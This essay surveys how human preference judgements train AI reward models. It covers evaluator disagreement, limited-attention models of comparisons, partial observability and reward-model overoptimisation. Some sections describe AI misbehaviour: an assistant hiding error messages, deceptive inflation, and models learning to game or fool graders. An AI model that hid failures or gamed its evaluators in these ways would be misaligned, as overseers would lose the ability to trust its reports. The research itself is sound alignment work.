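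Specker, Forster and colleagues (2020), in *Warm, lively, rough?*, compared how people describe art with how much they like it. They asked 100 students, half of them studying art history, to rate three abstract artworks on 14 scales. The private share was 0.86 for whether people liked a work, but only 0.34 for whether it looked warm or cold and 0.41 for happy or sad. Some descriptions were less widely shared, with a private share of 0.67 for whether a work looked aggressive or peaceful. Art history students agreed with each other no more than the other students did, so lack of training doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. All these figures are rough because the study used only three artworks.

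Art is an easy place to find disagreement, and evaluators of AI systems usually have more to go on than taste. For Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, 16 people with at least a master's degree compared pairs of AI-written research reports, with at least three judging each of 5,651 pairs. Two judges of the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. Since two people tossing coins would agree half the time, researchers often report a statistic called kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

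$$\kappa = \frac{0.714-0.5}{1-0.5} = 0.428.$$

Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts, which correspond to raw agreement of about 75% and 67% if chance agreement is 50% in both. The judges agreed more where claims are easier to check, but they still disagreed on about a quarter of the legal pairs. Lv and colleagues had removed reports with obvious errors and kept the two best for each question, so these figures show how often people agree when the reports are close in quality. The judges would surely have agreed more if one report in each pair had been garbled.

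With only three judges per pair, it is hard to tell evenly divided opinion from one eccentric vote. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 verdicts on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, and people often split widely. They also found that reward models' scores matched average human ratings less well when people disagreed about the answers or rated them about equally good. Part of that drop is expected, because answers of similar quality leave less variation for the scores to match. Reward models are still least informative about disputed or close choices, which is where evaluators most need help.

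### Three psychiatrists and their standards

The psychiatrists agreed poorly, even though they had attended a 90-minute session to discuss the scales and practise on examples. They rated each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and correctness. Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. By convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. The results ranged from 0.087, for how clearly a response set out the limits of what an AI can offer, to 0.295, for how well it reflected what the user had said.

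Jafari and colleagues report that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm. The three ratings of a response lay, on average, 0.598 points from their mean where the risk was encouraging suicide, 0.566 where it was encouraging self-harm, and 0.461 for responses about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. For comparison, ratings of 5, 4 and 3 would give 0.67. Their own table, however, shows slightly more disagreement about hallucinations, at 0.602. These gaps are small on a five-point scale, but agreement was among the weakest where a bad response could lead to a death.

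The most revealing disagreement was about the limits of AI. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this factor. Of the 170 responses that psychiatrist A gave a 4, C gave 163 a 2. C said a response earned a high mark only if it reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. For A, it was enough that a response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

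Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because their principles differed, not because they made mistakes. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, B for whatever would keep a person seeking help, and C for attention to culture and circumstances. On this reading, the average of their ratings is a compromise that matches none of their views, and more discussion would help only if one of them gave up a defensible view of good care.

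Random error could hardly produce C's pattern, so the principled reading is plausible for that factor. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so nobody knows how closely a second rating would have matched the first. The paper also takes C's high scores on the harm scales to mean that C saw more danger in the responses, but it describes every scale as running from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), which would mean that C saw less.

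The figures may also overstate the problem for RLHF. The intraclass correlation falls when one rater is stricter than another, even if they rank the responses identically. If A gives two responses 4 and 3 while C gives them 2 and 1, both would choose the same one in a comparison. Comparing responses removes the effect of strictness, but raters can still apply different standards. If only one of two responses reminds the user that it comes from an AI, C might choose it for that reason while A chooses the other.

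### Preferences formed in the asking

One person's verdicts can also change from day to day. In an experiment from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal details. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Someone who gives their usual verdict 80% of the time and the opposite verdict otherwise would also match themselves 68% of the time, since $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$.

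Participants repeated 74% of the choices they had called "much better" and 59% of those they had called "slightly better". This is consistent with firm preferences being more stable, but 75 comparisons are too few to be sure of the difference.

Some of these reversals may be slips or changes of mind. In other cases, the person may have had no settled preference until somebody asked. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence of this in experiments with bets, first published in 1971. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of $10 and another a 10% chance of $90, so that both are worth $9 on average. Many people choose the first when offered both, yet demand a higher price for the second when asked what they would sell each for. No single ranking of the bets fits both answers. This is probably because choosing draws attention to the odds, while setting a price draws attention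 to the sums of money. Psychologists concluded that people partly construct their preferences while answering, using whatever the question makes prominent.

If the same happens with AI answers, evaluators who pick the better of two might reward different qualities from evaluators who score each answer separately. Developers would then be measuring preferences that their own question had helped to produce. By contrast, changing the form of the question won't change whom people recognise in a clear photograph.

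*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a more direct test. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers, and in 200 trials the researchers secretly swapped the participant's choice. Some participants then gave reasons for preferring the answer they had rejected. Others did not report the swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so some trace of that preference had survived. Few people would defend an answer full of insults just because they were told they had chosen it. The construction of preferences probably matters most when the answers are close and the evaluator has little at stake.

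The psychiatrists explained their standards only after they had finished rating, and people can give sincere, coherent reasons that did not guide their choices. C's account is more convincing than most because it matches a pattern in the ratings.

### Whether anyone can show a mistake

If you guess a stranger's age from a photograph, a birth certificate can show how far out you were. Kramer and colleagues note that people estimate age accurately, which researchers could discover only because they knew the true ages. For judgements of value, there is often no known answer to check against.

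In an experiment from *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*, 30 people decided whether a display was more blue or more yellow, and also chose between options according to how much they valued them. Both kinds of choice took longer when the options were closer, and both fitted a model in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. But the researchers could mark the colour choices as right or wrong, whereas they could only check whether the value choices matched the person's own valuations. *Causal evidence for a domain-specific role of left superior frontal sulcus* reports that stimulating one frontal area changed its activity during perceptual choices but not during value-based ones. The two kinds of choice may therefore use partly different parts of the brain, though that wouldn't tell us whether a judgement of value can be mistaken.

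Agreement can't replace an independent check. Evaluators who all like precise figures will agree on answer A and all be wrong. People can also disagree without anyone being wrong. Kramer and colleagues asked one group of students how much each face resembled their own mother or father, and the average correlation between students' ratings was only 0.08. The students were comparing the faces with different parents, so they could all have been right.

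It is unclear how far the psychiatrists' dispute resembles this case. There may be no single correct standard for when an AI should remind users what it is, in which case a model needs information about whose standard to apply, or there may be one that either A or C has wrong. Part of the dispute may be factual. Jafari and colleagues suggest that strict reminders could reduce overreliance on AI but drive away people who have no other support. Researchers could measure how often each happens, and the result might change a psychiatrist's mind. Psychiatrists would still have to decide how much overreliance to accept in return for reaching more people.

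The same distinction applies to the care-home example. An evaluator could quickly look up answer A's figure and find that it is false, but could not look up whether answer C is better than B. If one evaluator came to prefer C on reflection and another still preferred B, neither could prove the other wrong.

### Seeing that something is wrong

Some philosophers think this contrast between seeing and judging is exaggerated. In an example from Crow (2014), you come across a gang torturing a cat and "see" at once that it is wrong, without any conscious reasoning. John McDowell compared values with colours. To be red is, roughly, to look red to people with normal sight in good light, yet redness is still real. Cruelty might likewise be a real feature of an act, although only people with a certain sensibility can notice it.

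McDowell also pointed out that while a red thing causes people to see red, a cruel act has to merit condemnation and not merely cause it. If nearly everyone with normal sight sees a thing as red in good light, there is little left to argue about, but an answer that nearly everyone approves of may still not deserve approval. A model that predicts approval perfectly could therefore still be wrong about value, even if McDowell is right that values are there to be perceived.

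In *Moral Perception Defended*, Audi (2015) takes the idea of perception more literally. He holds that people perceive wrongness by perceiving the ordinary facts it rests on, such as someone deliberately hurting an animal. According to *Moral Perception* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks people experience a "felt sense of connection" between the wrongness and the act they see, rather than sensing the wrongness as they would a colour or shape.

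The main objection is that you see the cat because light from it reaches your eyes, but the wrongness of hurting it does not seem to have any effect on you beyond that of the act itself. Audi replies that the act can cause your experience of its wrongness, and that this is enough for perception. A critic can answer that you would have the same experience if you had learned long ago that cruelty is wrong and now applied the rule too quickly to notice. The speed of a judgement does not show whether you perceived the wrongness or applied a rule.

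The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* also lists a problem about counterfactual knowledge. People know that torturing a cat would be wrong even if they have only imagined it, so this knowledge does not seem to require perception. The point applies to most evaluators of language models, who read about acts and seldom witness them.

For training, what the judge needs in order to make such judgements matters more than whether they count as perception. On Audi's account, you can perceive that an act is wrong only if you perceive the facts that make it wrong. With the cat, those facts are visible and nearly everyone reaches the same verdict, so a model could learn from such cases much as it learns from photographs. But the care-home evaluator could have excellent moral perception and still choose answer A, because an invented figure looks exactly like a real one.

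## What comparisons leave out, however many are collected

Collecting more judgements reduces random error, but not the mistakes that evaluators share, such as trusting the invented figure in the care-home example. In July 2026 Xing published a mathematical model of how limited attention affects comparisons. The model helps to work out which errors more data can fix.

### Close calls and hidden differences

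The model works with log odds. If 73% of evaluators choose an answer, the odds in its favour are about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. An even split has log odds of zero. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log odds equal the difference between the two scores. Xing replaces this with

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta^*.$$

Here $\Delta^*$ is the true difference in value, as a fully informed evaluator would judge it. The attention multiplier $\beta \ge 0$ sets how much the true difference affects the choice. The default $\eta$ covers anything else that pushes people towards one option, such as the order of the answers or a preference for a particular format.

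Suppose B is really better than A by 2, but evaluators pay so little attention to whether figures are accurate that $\beta$ is 0.1, and their liking for precise figures gives the log odds of choosing B a default of −1.2. The log odds are then $-1.2 + 0.1 \times 2 = -1$, so 27% of evaluators choose B and 73% choose A.

Votes can split almost evenly because the options are close in value or because people have trouble seeing the difference. Xing calls these cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". With no default, a true difference of 0.1 with a $\beta$ of 1 and a true difference of 5 with a $\beta$ of 0.02 both give log odds of 0.1. In both cases, 52.5% of people choose the better option, and a reward model would learn the same tiny gap. But in the second case, the worse answer might contain a dangerous error that few people notice.

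Xing takes the equation's form from rational inattention, an economic theory that people look more closely only while the likely benefit exceeds the effort. The theory makes the equation plausible but doesn't prove that people who judge AI answers follow it.

### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Uneven attention can mislead a reward model even when the majority is right about every pair. Call three answers X, Y and Z, and let their true values be 2, 1 and 0. Evaluators compare each pair equally often and have no defaults. In Xing's example, with $\varepsilon$ standing for a small positive number, their attention varies like this:

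| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Gap in fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 1 | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $-\tfrac{2}{3}\varepsilon$ |
| X over Z | 2 | $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\tfrac{8}{3}\varepsilon$ |
| Y over Z | 1 | $5\varepsilon$ | $5\varepsilon$ | $\tfrac{10}{3}\varepsilon$ |

Evaluators can see fairly easily that Y is better than Z, but struggle to see that X is better than either. This might happen if Y and Z were the same text apart from one sentence, while X had a different structure that made it harder to compare. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, X gets 52.5% of the votes against Y and the same against Z, while Y gets 62% against Z.

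A reward model has to give each answer a single score. When the log odds are small, fitting the Bradley-Terry model is nearly the same as least squares, which chooses the scores whose gaps come closest to the log odds. Only gaps matter, so we can set Z's score to zero and write $x$ and $y$ for the scores of X and Y. The fit then minimises

$$(x-y-\varepsilon)^2 + (x-\varepsilon)^2 + (y-5\varepsilon)^2.$$

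Setting the derivatives with respect to $x$ and $y$ to zero gives

$$2x-y=2\varepsilon, \qquad 2y-x=4\varepsilon.$$

Adding twice the first equation to the second gives $3x=8\varepsilon$, so $x=\tfrac{8}{3}\varepsilon$ and $y=\tfrac{10}{3}\varepsilon$. The reward model therefore ranks Y above X, although X is the best answer and most evaluators preferred it to Y.

Y's clear win over Z lifts its score above X's, despite X's narrow wins over both. Giving X and Y equal scores would increase the total squared error from $8.33\varepsilon^2$ to at least $9\varepsilon^2$. More votes would not change the result, because the calculation already uses the vote shares that an unlimited number of votes would produce. The reversal does not depend on the approximation either, since Xing found that the exact fit gives the same order at $\varepsilon=0.4$, where X wins 60% of the votes against each rival and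 Y wins 88% against Z.

The fitted scores also depend on which comparisons the developers collect. If they showed X against Y more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, the least-squares fit would put X first.

### Looking for cycles

Developers can check whether any set of scores could reproduce the log odds exactly. Xing proves that this is possible only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Scores always pass, since

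$$(s_X-s_Y)+(s_Y-s_Z)+(s_Z-s_X)=0.$$

In the example, the log odds from X to Y to Z and back to X sum to $\varepsilon+5\varepsilon-\varepsilon=5\varepsilon$, so no scores can fit them. If evaluators had paid equal attention to all three pairs, the log odds would have been in the proportions 1, 1 and −2, which sum to zero.

Data can pass this test and still be misleading. If evaluators like precise figures, every answer with one gets the same bonus, and the bonuses cancel out around any cycle of comparisons. A reward model can fit such votes perfectly and learn to score answers higher for containing precise figures, as if the figures were part of the answers' value.

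Xing applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Excluding ties and pairs of models that were rarely compared left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Random variation alone produces some cycles, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes in which the odds depended only on one score per model. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the real log odds and an average of 2.5% in the simulations. Fewer than 1% of the simulations reached 4.2%.

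A single score per model therefore fits these votes closely, but not exactly. Xing acknowledges that uneven attention is only one possible explanation, because pooling votes from people with different tastes can also produce cycles. The excess was largest for requests about code, which Xing considers the hardest to judge, though there were too few votes to be confident. It was absent for mathematics, which doesn't fit the attention explanation well if mathematical answers are also hard to check. Counting each tie as half a win weakened the overall result enough that chance could plausibly explain it.

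### What choices alone cannot settle

In the care-home example, log odds of −1 could come from a true difference of 2 in favour of B, little attention and a default against B. They could also come from a true difference of 1 in favour of A, a $\beta$ of 1 and no default. The votes would be identical, although A is the better answer only in the second case.

Xing shows that the same trick always works. Take any values $v_i$ and $v_j$ for two answers and any level of attention $\beta_{ij}$. The observed log odds $\ell_{ij}$ will fit if the default is

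$$\eta_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - \beta_{ij}(v_i-v_j).$$

Without some further assumption or measurement, choices put no limit on what the true values are. If we assume there are no defaults, the majority must be right about which answer is better, but the difference could still be any size. A larger reward model would not remove this ambiguity. Developers can measure some defaults separately, for example by showing the same two answers in both orders to see how much the order matters. A liking for precise figures is harder to measure, because removing the figure also changes the answer.

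Even with no defaults and a known level of attention, the number of votes needed rises steeply as attention falls. Suppose that one answer is better by $\delta$, and that developers want at most a probability $\alpha$ of picking the wrong one. Xing proves that the number of votes $n$ must satisfy

$$n \ge \frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}.$$

With a difference of 1 and a 5% chance of error, this requires at least 4 votes when $\beta$ is 1, 324 when it is 0.1, and 32,400 when it is 0.01. No number of votes is enough when $\beta$ is zero. If there is also an unknown default towards the worse answer, collecting more votes can make developers more confident of the wrong conclusion.

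### Evaluators who see only the log

An evaluator may study everything on the screen and still see only part of what a system did. Lang and colleagues' first example was the assistant that hides error messages. In their second, both of the failures they describe can occur. An assistant has installed Python and can stop there or try to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. The attempt has a 50% chance of success. Compared with stopping, success is worth 5 and failure −1. The standard log reports only failures. The assistant can switch on detailed logging, which also reports success, but the user dislikes long logs, so a success is then worth only 4.

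When the log contains nothing about NumPy, the assistant may have installed it successfully or may not have tried. A user who puts the chance of success at $p$ will value that log at $5p$. The table gives the true average value of each way of behaving, followed by the averages a suspicious user and a trusting user would assign.

| Behaviour | True value | Suspicious user ($p=0.1$) | Trusting user ($p=0.9$) |
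|---|---|---|---|
| Install with the standard log | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with the detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Stop without trying | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The best behaviour is to install NumPy with the standard log. The suspicious user's feedback instead favours the detailed log, so the assistant gives up some real value to prove that it did the work, which is overjustification. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. The trusting user takes silence as a sign of success, so their feedback favours doing nothing, a case of deceptive inflation.

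No level of trust between these two would lead training to the best behaviour. Stopping always leaves a silent log, while an attempt with the standard log might produce a visible failure, so stopping looks better whatever $p$ is. More ratings from the same users would only measure these misleading values more precisely.

### Crediting what the evaluator believed

Developers who knew $p$ could correct for it. Suppose they have learned from other logs that stopping is worth 0. If a user rates the silent log at 0.5 and thinks there is a 10% chance that it means success, the user must value success at $0.5/0.1=5$. The trusting user's rating also implies a value of $4.5/0.9=5$. The two users value success equally, and their ratings differ only because they believed different things about what had happened.

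Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard training failed to find the best behaviour in any of four test cases, while training that allowed for the evaluators' beliefs found it in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. The fourth case involved the assistant that can hide error messages. When its installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not it had arranged to hide any errors. If a user thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and rates the log at 10, that rating fits a value of 10 for each, but it also fits 20 for success with errors hidden and 0 for honest success. An assistant trained on the second set of values would learn to hide errors, and further ratings of that log could not show which set is right.

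Mistakes about the evaluators' beliefs also matter. Lang and colleagues prove that if the feedback leaves no ambiguity, small enough mistakes cause only small errors in the inferred values. But developers who estimate the suspicious user's $p$ as 0.05 instead of 0.1 would infer that success is worth 10, twice its real value.

Lang and Forré extended the idea in 2025 to evaluators who see everything but can't judge it. If someone believes a flawed mathematical proof after reading every line, their approval would count in favour of correct proofs rather than the flawed one.

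This requires a model of the evaluator's beliefs, but Lang and Forré show that the model need not be exact. It can use different features from those the person thinks in, as long as it is flexible enough to represent any values the person might hold and any feedback they might give. For instance, it might have no single feature for politeness but several finer ones that add up to it. A more flexible model needs more varied feedback, though. A model with 1,000 features that can vary independently has 1,000 unknown weights, and the feedback can determine them all only if it covers at least 1,000 suitably different beliefs. Developers would therefore need evaluators to consider a wide range of situations, and collecting more verdicts on familiar ones wouldn't help.

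### What timing and gaze can add

Several researchers want to record how people choose as well as what they choose. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the time each choice takes to find the average preference of people who disagree. They assume that people choose once the evidence for one option reaches a threshold, as in the experiment with blue and yellow displays, so people with stronger preferences choose faster.

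If 60% of people prefer A by 1 and 40% prefer B by 3, B is better by 0.6 on average, but with a threshold of 1, A still gets 53% of the votes. The people with the stronger preference would take less than half as long to choose, so response times give information about strength of preference that the vote count leaves out. Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times together can recover the average preference, even if each person makes only one choice. They tested the method on simulated data and on an experiment in which people chose between payments at different dates. The standard datasets of AI comparisons don't yet include response times.

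The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold. If thresholds differ, a hasty person will seem to have strong preferences about everything. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing response times only within groups where they mean roughly the same thing, such as one person's answers. In simulations, its method matched standard training using 61–83% of the data. But it doesn't compare people with each other, which Echenique and colleagues need to do to calculate an average.

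Xing looked at response times in an earlier experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was greatest. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference, but the response time contained some. How much a given difference shifted people's choices also varied sixfold between participants, so it is realistic for $\beta$ to differ between evaluators.

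But everyone in that experiment could see both bars. Response times can indicate how strongly people feel about what they noticed, but are unlikely to reveal a difference that nobody noticed. The care-home evaluator, for example, may choose A quickly because she likes its precise figure, and her speed would then look like evidence of a strong preference.

Records of what people read are more useful here. For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues asked 300 people to compare AI answers whose text stayed blurred until they moved the mouse over it. People were more likely to skip the later parts of the answers. Rereading was associated with more agreement with other evaluators, and long reading times with less. With such records, developers could avoid treating a vote as a judgement of the last paragraph when the evaluator never reached it. The records would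 not help when an evaluator reads every word but believes an invented figure.

Such data can also improve a model's predictions of uninformed judgements without improving its predictions of informed ones. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded people's mouse movements and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. Adding these records to the text raised a reward model's accuracy in predicting people's choices from 55% to 64%. The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because Chang and colleagues selected the most useful measurements from all the data before they tested the model. More importantly, the model was predicting choices that people usually made about subjects they didn't know well.

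### Paying for attention instead of votes

In Xing's model, the information in a comparison grows with the square of the evaluator's attention, $\beta$, when attention is low. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 would make one comparison as informative as roughly 100 at the old level. If having evaluators check every factual claim achieved this at 20 times the cost, developers would still get about five times as much information per dollar. AI assistance might lower that cost.

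Developers would also need to be careful about which comparisons they repeat. When an evenly split vote is due to a hidden difference, a few careful checks would be more useful than extra votes, even though the reward model is least certain there and more votes might seem the obvious remedy. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few labour-intensive judgements, made with a full view of what the system did, with many quick ones. They also suggest letting evaluators question the system about what it did, but that would require a way to get honest answers from it, the problem Christiano and colleagues set out to solve.

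Different questions can also help. Lang and Forré allow for evaluators to judge imagined situations instead of real outputs. The care-home evaluator can say which answer she would prefer if A's figure were false, without knowing whether it is. Her response would show how much she cares about accuracy, which her original vote for A did not. Someone with access to the sources could check the figure separately. But the developers would first have to suspect that figures might be invented and think to ask her.

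## Whether the learned standard survives being optimised

Even a reward model fitted to careful comparisons contains errors, and training pushes another model towards whatever scores highest. Nate Soares raised this problem in reply to Katja Grace's argument that machines could learn values as well as they have learned faces. He said that if you ask a system for the most face-like image possible, the result does not look much like a human face. If the same is true of values, a system could judge ordinary cases well and still pick something terrible when it searches for the highest score.

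### Typical faces and the most face-like image

A face generator learns which images are common among photographs of faces and draws a new one at random from that range. Some readers of Grace's essay therefore replied that face generators never search for the most face-like image. One reader gave a generator the most probable setting of its random inputs and got an ordinary human face.

To make the image Soares had in mind, you would start with some image and keep changing its pixels to raise its score from a classifier, a program that scores how strongly an image seems to show a face. Google's DeepDream worked roughly like this in 2015 and filled its pictures with eyes and dogs' heads. A classifier learns to tell one kind of photograph from another, so nothing in its training corrects its scores for the strange images that such a search produces.

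RLHF combines sampling from the starting model with maximising the learned reward. Lowering $\beta$, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, shifts RLHF from mostly sampling to mostly maximising.

Suppose a generator produces one freak image in a million, and a classifier wrongly gives it 5 points more than ordinary faces, which all score the same. At $\beta = 1$ the freak image appears about 0.015% of the time, at $\beta = 0.5$ about 2% of the time, and at $\beta = 0.25$ more than 99% of the time. The classifier's mistake is the same in all three cases. A developer who tested only the two milder settings could easily conclude that it was safe to lower $\beta$ further.

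Sampling is enough for many purposes. Someone who wants a good essay can ask for a typical example of the essays that people rate highly. But people also want AI to do things nobody has done, such as find a treatment for a disease that has none. No collection of examples contains the answer, so the system has to propose something unfamiliar, and its success depends on how well some standard ranks unfamiliar proposals. One of Grace's critics predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would produce nightmarish faces if a classifier steered it towards them.

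Another critic added that people would notice at once if a search for faces had gone wrong, but might well miss a flaw in an elaborate plan. Grace's analogy is therefore a good reason to expect machines to learn what ordinary good outcomes look like, but a weaker reason to trust them to rank outcomes nobody has seen.

### Agents that do not seek high marks

The alignment researcher Alex Turner agrees that a determined search for high scores would end badly. In 2022 he said he was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that could withstand a system as intelligent as the one whose plans it grades. But he denies that a trained agent has to search for high scores.

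In Turner's example, a mother wants her son to take school seriously. If she gets him to care about whether she rates him as hard-working, he has a reason to look for plans that fool her. He would have no such reason if he cared about working hard, because fooling her would not get any work done. Turner thinks many proposals for aligning AI would produce systems that pursue high ratings, when developers should aim for systems that pursue what the ratings are meant to measure.

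He also thinks a motive can work well without being perfect. He describes a person's liking for candy as thousands of small habits, such as reaching for candy when it is in view. Someone who lost one of these habits would still like candy. A grader has to be right about every plan a system might think of, whereas a motive only has to guide the agent well in the situations it meets.

An agent that can think about its own thinking would avoid ideas that might mislead it. Turner imagines an AI that wants to make diamonds. It could work on better ways of making them, or it could imagine in detail a malign superintelligence that might convince it that some useless plan would produce a huge number of diamonds. The AI can predict that imagining the superintelligence would lead to fewer diamonds, so it has no reason to do it.

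One reader objected that this moves the difficulty elsewhere, because training might give an agent somewhat different motives from the ones developers wanted, and a capable agent would then pursue those. Another reader thought that an agent with no examples to copy and no true reward to learn from would have to judge its plans by some learned measure of success.

Turner's reply also concerns what a trained agent wants, but training reinforces high-scoring behaviour whatever the agent wants. He describes reward as shaping an agent's habits, whether or not the agent pursues it. If evaluators approve of invented figures, a model could acquire the habit of inventing them without caring about anyone's ratings. A developer can even search for high scores using a model that does no searching itself, by generating many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one.

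### The best of n answers

In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ answers to a request, a reward model scores them all, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This method is useful for studying overoptimisation because a simple formula gives the distance between the selected answers and the model's usual ones.

Rank all the answers that the model might give, and let $u$ be the share of them that a particular answer outscores. For one random answer, every value of $u$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The best of $n$ answers falls below a given $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so its probability density is $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

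$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n=16$ this is $2.773 - 0.938 = 1.835$. Since $e^{1.835}$ is about 6.3, the selected answers are, on a geometric average, about six times as likely as they were before selection. The distance grows slowly after that and is only about 10 even with 60,000 answers.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI measured how the true quality of answers changes as they are optimised against a learned reward model. Paying people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true quality. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and used the smaller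 models to select answers.

As $n$ grew, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while true quality rose at first and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the average true quality $R$ followed

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d).$$

The constant $a$ sets how quickly selection improves quality at first, and $b$ sets how quickly errors offset that gain. Quality peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at $d = a/b$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

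With the made-up values $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, the formula gives:

| Answers drawn ($n$) | KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

A developer using these numbers would get most of the possible benefit from 16 answers. Beyond about 150, adding more would make the selected answers worse, although their scores would keep rising.

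Gao and colleagues think this fall comes mainly from answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, for example, a reward model may keep favouring length well past the point where it helps. Random error alone would not produce the fall. If a learned score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, then half of any increase in the score is real, so harder selection raises true quality by less than the score but never lowers it.

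They found much the same pattern when they trained the model by reinforcement learning instead of selecting among its answers, though the curve had a slightly different shape:

$$R = d\,(a - b\ln d).$$

Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from training, yet its quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. OpenAI had added a penalty for moving away from the starting model to InstructGPT's training to limit overoptimisation, but here the penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not give better answers at any distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

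### More data and newer reward models

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the measure of true quality and trained models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then used each trained model to select from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests, and recorded the highest true quality it reached at any $n$.

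More comparisons raised this peak, but only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Aouad and colleagues also derive the pattern from a simple theory. Suppose that true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, that there are $M$ comparisons, and that a share $p$ of all possible answers is relevant to a given request. If $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, the average gain from selection is at most

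$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit on data arises because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different answers, and they give no information about any others. A developer can do no better than pick the best of the relevant answers among them, and the best of many draws from a bell curve is only slightly better than the best of a few. If every answer is relevant ($p=1$), the limit is $3.8\sigma$ for 600 comparisons and $5.2\sigma$ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37%.

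This theory explains why gains level off, but not why quality would fall. In the proof, the reward model gives each answer a score equal to its expected quality given the comparisons, so choosing higher-scoring answers never lowers quality on average. When quality does fall, the reward model must have scored some answers higher than the comparisons justified. Scoring unfamiliar answers more cautiously could therefore reduce the decline, even without more data.

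Aouad and colleagues found the same slow growth when they added random noise that reversed about a third of the labels. They analysed the height of the peak but not how far quality drops beyond it. They left tests with human judgements, and tests with full training instead of selection, to future work.

Overoptimisation can also happen without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation and similar methods, developers train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements used as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

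Developers can collect fresh judgements as the model changes. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $b\,d\ln k$ to the final quality. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining on updated human feedback slows overoptimisation, with smaller gains each round.

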